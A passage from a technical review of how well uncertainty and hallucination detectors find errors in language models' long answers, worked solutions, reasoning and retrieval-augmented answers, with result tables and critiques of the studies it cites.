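An answer that never mentions the claim counts as neutral. If a model invents a childhood illness in one biography and none of the other 25 mentions it, all 25 are neutral and the entropy is zero. A true claim that 13 answers include and 12 leave out scores 0.69. The score therefore depends partly on how often the model raises a topic, the problem that the short questions in the 2024 biography test were meant to solve. Later false claims may score lower because they are stranger details that few other answers mention, rather than because the model is more confident about them.

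The study also found that when a false claim begins, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities jumps, then loses half of the increase in less than one token. The model's disagreement with a larger model from the same family takes about three to five tokens to halve. Averaging entropy over tokens could hide such a brief jump, as it can in short answers.

Chakrabarti does report an AUROC for how well a score based on disagreement with the 14B model separates tokens in false claims from tokens in true ones. It was 0.68 for the 0.6B model and 0.71 for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. This gives no sign that larger models' errors are harder to find, at least at those sizes and with a 14B model for comparison.

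A fair test of claim-level detection would compare true and false claims within the same answer. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising which people are obscure, just as a probe can recognise a question's subject. Error rates differ greatly between answers. For Qwen3 32B on biographies, a claim had about nine times the odds of being wrong if it came from an answer one standard deviation worse than average. The odds also rose about fivefold from the start of an answer to the end.

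### Scoring a whole long answer

Fujikawa and Sato tested the same types of detector on short and long answers from the same models, which allows a more direct comparison. For long answers they used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual responses, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. They trained each detector separately for each task. These are the AUROCs averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.3 70B:

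| Detector | TriviaQA | LongFact, 256 tokens | LongFact, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Probe on one token near the end | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Average of features over all tokens | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Highest value of each feature over all tokens | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Every detector did worse on long answers, and the probe that predicts semantic entropy fell almost to chance. This may be because its training target hardly varied, which would have left the probe little to learn from. Five long answers to the same prompt will rarely have exactly the same meaning, so they may nearly always form five groups, with an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. The experiment did not include semantic entropy computed from samples, so this explanation is untested.

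The detectors that use every token lost less. This makes sense if a false claim affects activations mainly near where it appears. A single token near the end may carry little trace of an error made 200 tokens earlier, and averaging across tokens dilutes the signal. Taking each feature's highest value across tokens preserves a strong signal wherever it occurs.

The labels are a serious weakness. GPT-5 mini judged each long answer as a whole, using only its own knowledge. It marked 20% of Mistral Nemo's shorter test answers as hallucinated but only 10% of the longer ones, which had almost four times as many tokens. If each quarter of a longer answer independently had a 20% chance of containing an error, the whole answer would have about a 59% chance of containing one.

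Fujikawa and Sato found that adding the length instruction changed the content a great deal. With the original prompts, the hallucination rates of the two instruction-trained models were 84% and 73%. With the instruction and a limit of 256 tokens, they fell to 12% and 15%. Chakrabarti's results on similar prompts make these low rates look doubtful. Even for Qwen3 32B, a quarter of the claims had no support, and if errors were independent, 90% of answers with eight claims would contain at least one. The rates may have fallen because the models wrote vaguer text when asked for more, or because the judge missed isolated errors in long answers.

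For the same reasons, the higher scores at 1,024 tokens do not show that longer answers are easier to check. The prompts and error rates also changed, and the 70B model's training data contained only 35 hallucinated answers at that length. Its test data contained 75, but the set had five answers per prompt, so these 75 may come from as few as 15 prompts.

A score for the whole answer also gives a user limited help. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, a user who gets a correct warning still has to check all ten. Fujikawa and Sato suggest using the token features to locate errors, but they have not tested this.

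### Step-by-step solutions

In a worked solution, each step depends on the ones before it, but the final answer is often short and easy to mark. *OpenHalDet*, published in June 2026, tests the same detectors on several kinds of task, and its mathematics and science prompts ask for step-by-step solutions. The next table shows AUROCs averaged over two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B) and two Qwen3 models (8B and 14B).

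| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Science theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Lexical agreement | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MIND, a trained probe | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The first column is only a rough guide to closed-book performance because it averages eight question sets, and only two of them, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, require free-form answers without a passage or a list of options. The mathematics column combines SVAMP and GSM8K.

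Some detectors still work on step-by-step text. Self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer, did better on mathematics than on question answering for all four models. Semantic entropy did badly on mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52 for the Llama models.

Lexical agreement used the same five samples and averaged 0.74, so the problem must come from the grouping or the weighting rather than the samples. When two solutions reach the same answer by different steps, neither text entails the other, and the program may put them in separate groups. If this happens on most questions, the number of groups reflects the variety of methods more than doubt about the answer.

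Weighting the samples by their probabilities may be just as damaging. If each sample's probability is the product of its token probabilities, small per-token differences add up over a long solution. Suppose two solutions reach different answers and have log-probabilities of −30 and −35. The first then gets 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy is only 0.04 nats, although the samples disagree completely.

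A simple remedy for both problems is to extract the final answers, group them and count each sample equally. This would turn the task back into a short-answer test. Farquhar and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty on SVAMP by asking for an answer in one sentence. Grouping final answers would not detect a faulty step that happens to lead to the right result, but the marking in *OpenHalDet* does not cover such steps either.

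### Reasoning before a factual answer

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer a factual question. Whether this hides their uncertainty depends on which part of the text a detector uses. If x is the question, r a piece of reasoning and a the final answer, then

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(a | r, x), summed over all possible pieces of reasoning

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to Paris six times out of ten and to Lyon four times. The city is already in the reasoning when the model writes its answer, so the answer has a probability of 0.99 in either case. The entropy of the answer given the reasoning is only 0.06 nats, which suggests near certainty. If a tester instead samples the reasoning and the answer together ten times, the answers split six to four and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Sampling ten answers after one fixed piece of reasoning would miss this disagreement,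 just as keeping a false statement in the prompt can make all the answers in a biography test agree.

Reasoning could also make detection easier. A model might recall several candidates, reject the inconsistent ones and settle on the right answer in nearly every sample, while its wrong answers still varied from sample to sample. But if the reasoning starts from the same misconception every time, the samples will agree on a false answer, and the extra text will make that answer more persuasive.

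The experiments on long answers do not settle which effect is stronger. Chakrabarti switched off the models' reasoning mode, and *OpenHalDet* has no direct-answer version of its mathematics tasks. In Chauhan and colleagues' short-answer tests on SimpleQA, token probabilities worked much worse than repeated samples for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which can reason before answering, but the two methods worked about equally well for GPT-4o, which answers directly. Hidden uncertainty would produce this pattern, though the models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would run one model on the same factual questions with its reasoning switched on and off, and compare scores from the final tokens with scores from complete new samples.

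## Carrying results over to answers based on retrieved documents

When a model answers a question x with retrieved documents d in its prompt, its sampled answers a come from P(a | x, d) instead of P(a | x). An uncertainty score then measures how uncertain the model is given the documents, and an error in them can make the model more certain of a wrong answer.

### One question with four kinds of passage

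Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The answer is Old Trafford. Suppose that without documents a model says "Old Trafford" in seven of ten samples and "Wembley Stadium" in three, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.61 nats. Invented sample counts show what different passages could do:

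| Passage in the prompt | Old Trafford | Wembley | Entropy | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct: names Old Trafford | 10 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Irrelevant: about Darwin's *Origin of Species* | 7 | 3 | 0.61 | Probably right |
| False: names Wembley | 0 | 10 | 0 | Wrong |
| Conflicting: two passages, one naming each stadium | 5 | 5 | 0.69 | Right half the time |

The correct and false passages produce the same entropy because the model copies the passage in both cases. Sampling therefore cannot separate the right answer from the wrong one, as with confident errors in closed-book tests.

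Models do not always respond this way. Given the irrelevant passage, a model might reply in all ten samples that the text does not name the stadium. Its entropy would fall to zero even though the passage gave no information about the answer. Given conflicting passages, it might follow the same one every time. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the question "Can pregnant women drink coffee?" One document says coffee is safe in pregnancy, another warns that too much can be risky, and the model relies on the first to give a confident but incomplete answer.

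A correct passage can also raise uncertainty if it conflicts with what the model has learned. Suppose a model answers "Wembley" in all ten samples without documents, and a correct passage changes six of them to "Old Trafford". The entropy rises from 0 to 0.67 even though the most common answer is now right.

### True answers and faithful answers

An answer is true if it agrees with established knowledge, and faithful if the supplied documents entail it. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which the input text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998. That answer is true but unfaithful, while an answer of 2001 would have been faithful but false.

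The task determines which of these counts as an error. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what it says, including its mistakes, while someone who asks when Google began wants the real year. A detector can therefore have different AUROCs on the same answers, one for finding false answers and one for finding unfaithful ones.

Hajji and colleagues count "1998" as a hallucination because the model departed from its input. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) count only false statements as hallucinations, whether or not the retrieved documents support them.

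### Errors with and without a passage to check against

Hajji and colleagues divide errors into two categories. An extrinsic hallucination is a wrong or invented answer to a question that the model has to answer from its training. For example, a model might describe the habitat of an animal that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text or adds something the text does not support. They tested intrinsic errors with three kinds of passage:

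- The passage lacks the answer. It might give the year a bridge opened but not its cost, and the model states a cost anyway.
- The passage contradicts real-world knowledge, as in the Google example, and the model is supposed to follow the passage.
- The passage contradicts itself, so the model should not give a definite answer.

The comparison covered six open models with roughly 7B to 12B parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen families. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors, but it and the other sampling methods did poorly on intrinsic ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and perplexity 0.504, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

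A detector called RAUQ reached 0.709 on the same answers. It combines each token's probability with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The original version uses the weight on the preceding token. A new version that averages the weights over the whole input reached 0.722.

This supports the idea that a model can misread a passage in the same way every time. But the comparison changes the questions as well as adding passages, and all three kinds of passage were chosen to cause trouble, so it does not show how semantic entropy performs on ordinary retrieved documents. Where the passage contradicts real-world knowledge, the marking also counts some true answers as errors, and a detector of false answers should not flag those. RAUQ also had an advantage because Hajji and colleagues tuned one of its settings on the benchmarks they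 used to compare the methods.

Combining question sets hides the weakness. Across all the sets, semantic entropy scored 0.772 for Qwen, close to RAUQ's 0.784. As with easy and hard closed-book questions, a detector can do well on a mixture by recognising which set a question comes from. Similarly, RAUQ's scores for Mistral 7B's responses were generally higher when the passage could not answer the question, but they separated right from wrong responses less well among the unanswerable questions alone.

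### Lower scores do not always mean worse detection

Soudani and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they asked the same questions with and without documents. They used 3,000 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA, and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These are the average scores on PopQA, where "disagreement" measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning:

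| Model and score | No document | Irrelevant document | Documents from a search program | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Llama 2 7B, disagreement | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Mistral 7B, disagreement | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The entropies exceed 2.30 because they come from the 2023 formula, which has no such maximum.

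Even an irrelevant document lowered the average uncertainty. For Llama, this drop must come from questions where the document changed the answer, because semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 where the answer stayed the same. The changed answers may include many similarly worded refusals, but Soudani and colleagues do not report how often the models refused, so this explanation is untested.

They also proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a prompt includes documents that are true and do not conflict. One is that an irrelevant document should leave uncertainty about the same if the answer does not change. The other four appear below, with semantic entropy results for Llama 2 on PopQA, using documents retrieved by the search program Contriever.

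| Situation | Uncertainty should | Average without → with documents | Questions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, supported by the documents | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 | 72% |
| Same answer, contradicted by the documents | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 | 32% |
| Wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 | 94% |
| Right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 | 29% |

The averages fall in every row, so semantic entropy fails the two rules that require a rise. In this version of the test, however, the researchers assumed without checking that the documents supported any answer matching the reference and contradicted any other, although a search can return irrelevant text. A second version, which used an entailment model to compare the answers with the documents, gave similar results.

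Breaking these rules does not necessarily lower AUROC, because lowering all the scores equally does not change their order. In the table, wrong answers given with documents still have higher average entropy (3.38 and 3.41) than right ones (3.16 and 3.01). A threshold tuned on closed-book answers is a more immediate problem. For example, a threshold of 4 would flag a typical wrong answer in the second row without documents but miss it once they are added.

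Soudani and colleagues did find that AUROC often fell with retrieval, except when they supplied a document known to be relevant. To correct the scores, they multiplied each one by a number that depends on how well the documents support the answer:

corrected score = (1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05R₁ − 0.90R₂) × original score

E measures how closely the answers given with and without documents agree. R₁ measures how strongly the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ how strongly they support the answer given with them. All three range from 0 to 1. With Contriever, the correction raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-Open, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

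Most of the weight is on R₂, so the correction mainly tests whether the answer is faithful to the documents. This works if the documents are true. If a false passage changes the answer from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley", R₂ is about 1 and the other two terms are about 0. The correction then multiplies the wrong answer's uncertainty by 0.30, which makes the answer look safer.

### Combining truth and faithfulness

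Fadeeva and colleagues proposed a method called FRANQ, which estimates the probability that an answer is true by considering two possibilities:

P(true) = F × P(true if faithful) + (1 − F) × P(true if unfaithful)

F is the probability that the documents support the answer, estimated with AlignScore. The method combines F with two estimates of the chance that the answer is true, one if it is faithful to the documents and one if it is not. For short answers, the first estimate comes from semantic entropy and the second from the sum of eigenvalues, a smoother count of the distinct meanings among the samples. If F is 0.9 and the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, the answer has a 75% chance of being true (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). Converting the two uncertainty scores into probabilities requires some answers already marked as true or false.

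The FRANQ evaluation used 200 training and 1,000 test questions from each of TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The table shows the average AUPRC, which can be compared only within a column because error rates differ between columns.

| Score | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Falcon 3B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.496 |
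| Best standard score for each model | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.702 | 0.467 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.466 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.415 | 0.432 | 0.666 | 0.376 |

FRANQ scores highest for every model, but its lead over the best standard score is only 0.002 for Llama 3B and is clear only for Gemma. The best standard score has an advantage because it was picked after seeing the results, but FRANQ has a similar one because Fadeeva and colleagues chose its two uncertainty scores by their performance in these experiments. AlignScore's low figures show that faithfulness to the retrieved text alone is a poor guide to truth, even with real Wikipedia passages.

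The results for long answers are less consistent. On claims from 76 questions, the same version of FRANQ had a higher AUPRC than every standard score with Llama 3B and Falcon 3B, but not with Llama 8B or Gemma 4B.

Two further tests with Llama 3B used worse passages. In one, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones. In the other, GPT-4o rewrote half of them to include plausible false details, such as a wrong date or place. These are the AUPRCs, again comparable only within a column:

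| Score | Half irrelevant | Half falsified |
|---|---|---|
| FRANQ | 0.695 | 0.813 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.507 | 0.659 |
| Probability of the answer without documents | 0.502 | 0.801 |

The last score measures how probable the model's answer remains when the documents are removed from the prompt. It was the worst individual score when the passages were irrelevant and the best when they were falsified. A false passage can make "Wembley" very probable, but the model may still assign "Old Trafford" a higher probability without the passage.

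FRANQ would normally miss this kind of error because both of its uncertainty scores use samples drawn with the documents in the prompt. For the falsified passages, Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replaced semantic entropy with the probability of the answer without documents. People running a deployed system would not know when to make this change, so the 0.813 is not evidence that one fixed version of FRANQ handles both kinds of bad passage.

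### Estimating whether the passages are useful

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small network to predict how useful a passage is to a particular model. For the training data, they gave the model one passage at a time and recorded whether it answered correctly and whether the passage supported the answer. In use, the network rates each of five retrieved passages, and the highest rating determines the system's confidence. Averaging the published AUROCs over six question sets gives:

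| Score | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Plain entropy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Much of passage utility's lead comes from RefuNQ, which includes unanswerable questions about things that do not exist. Passage utility scored 0.80 to 0.82 on that set, and none of the other four methods scored above 0.68. Without RefuNQ, passage utility and P(True) both average 0.80 for Llama. The passage utility network also takes the question as input and is trained separately for each question set, so it may learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong, as the closed-book probes could. It is not given the final answer, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question with the same passages would get the same score.

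When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata gave every model retrieved passages, the ranking of the closed-book detectors varied by model. Semantic entropy beat plain entropy for Gemma and Mistral but fell below both plain entropy and perplexity for Llama. Retrieval may not be the cause, since they did not repeat the test without passages. P(True) beat semantic entropy in 15 of the 18 pairings of model and question set, but it had also done so in some closed-book tests. To show that passages change the ranking, a study would have to compare the detectors on the same questions and models with and without them.

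They also compared Gemma 2 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. Perplexity and most entropy-based scores had noticeably lower AUROCs for the largest model than for the smaller ones, while P(True) improved with size. When the 2B model answered only the 80% of questions that passage utility rated least uncertain, it got 68% right, compared with 65% for the 27B model answering every question. The 27B model was still more accurate when its questions were selected the same way, getting 74% right.

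### Different ways of using retrieved text

The way a system uses its documents can change its uncertainty without changing its accuracy much. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight retrieval methods on questions about health, code, science, mathematics and general subjects. They turned every task into a multiple-choice question and measured uncertainty by the size of the prediction set, which is the number of options a system has to keep for the right answer to be among them about 90% of the time.

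The table compares Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval with two of the methods. The basic method puts all the documents into one prompt. REPLUG runs the model separately with each document and combines the resulting probabilities. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average set size.

| Question set | No retrieval | Basic retrieval | REPLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact (claims in conversations) | 47%, 2.55 | 72%, 2.05 | 71%, 2.69 |
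| CRAG (general questions) | 55%, 2.61 | 68%, 2.29 | 67%, 3.72 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45%, 2.62 | 54%, 2.65 | 51%, 2.24 |
| ODEX (code) | 88%, 1.66 | 86%, 1.69 | 86%, 3.50 |

On CRAG, REPLUG is nearly as accurate as basic retrieval but has much larger prediction sets. On HealthVer, basic retrieval raises accuracy by nine points without reducing uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.76 between the average accuracy and uncertainty of the methods. Because this correlation is across methods, it does not show that uncertainty can be used to identify the wrong answers within any one method.

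Adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones lowered accuracy and raised uncertainty for most methods on DialFact and on a set of questions about a code repository. Soudani and colleagues, by contrast, found that uncertainty fell with irrelevant text. The answer format may explain the difference, because a model choosing from a list cannot repeat the same refusal in every sample. The model here also received useful documents along with the irrelevant ones, whereas in the earlier test it received only irrelevant ones.

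### Searching during the reasoning

Some systems search several times, using what they have read to write the next query, so an early mistake can determine which documents they find later. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, measure the resulting uncertainty with R²C, a method that produces ten alternative runs. In each run, it rewords a search query, tells the model to treat its earlier findings as unhelpful and search again, or asks the model to check its final answer against the evidence. The confidence score is the share of alternative runs that reach the original answer.

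They tested five such systems, all using Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and Musique, a set of questions that require several facts. The AUROCs are averages over the 15 pairings of system and question set:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| R²C | 0.820 |
| P(True) | 0.767 |
| Agreement after restarting from a random step | 0.765 |
| Agreement between completely new runs | 0.743 |
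| Agreement when only the last step changes | 0.706 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.575 |
| Plain entropy | 0.488 |

Plain entropy performs no better than chance. Semantic entropy does much worse than the simple count of meanings, although both use the same samples. A likely cause is that semantic entropy uses token probabilities, which may not reflect a model's uncertainty when it reasons before it answers.

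Varying the retrieved documents seems to help. R²C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for completely new runs and 6 when only the last step changed. But the methods also differ in how much of the reasoning they repeat, so the number of documents cannot explain the whole ranking.

The results on Musique are less certain because the systems answered only 10% to 17% of the questions correctly, or about 50 to 83 correct answers per system. Exact-match marking may also have rejected some correct answers.
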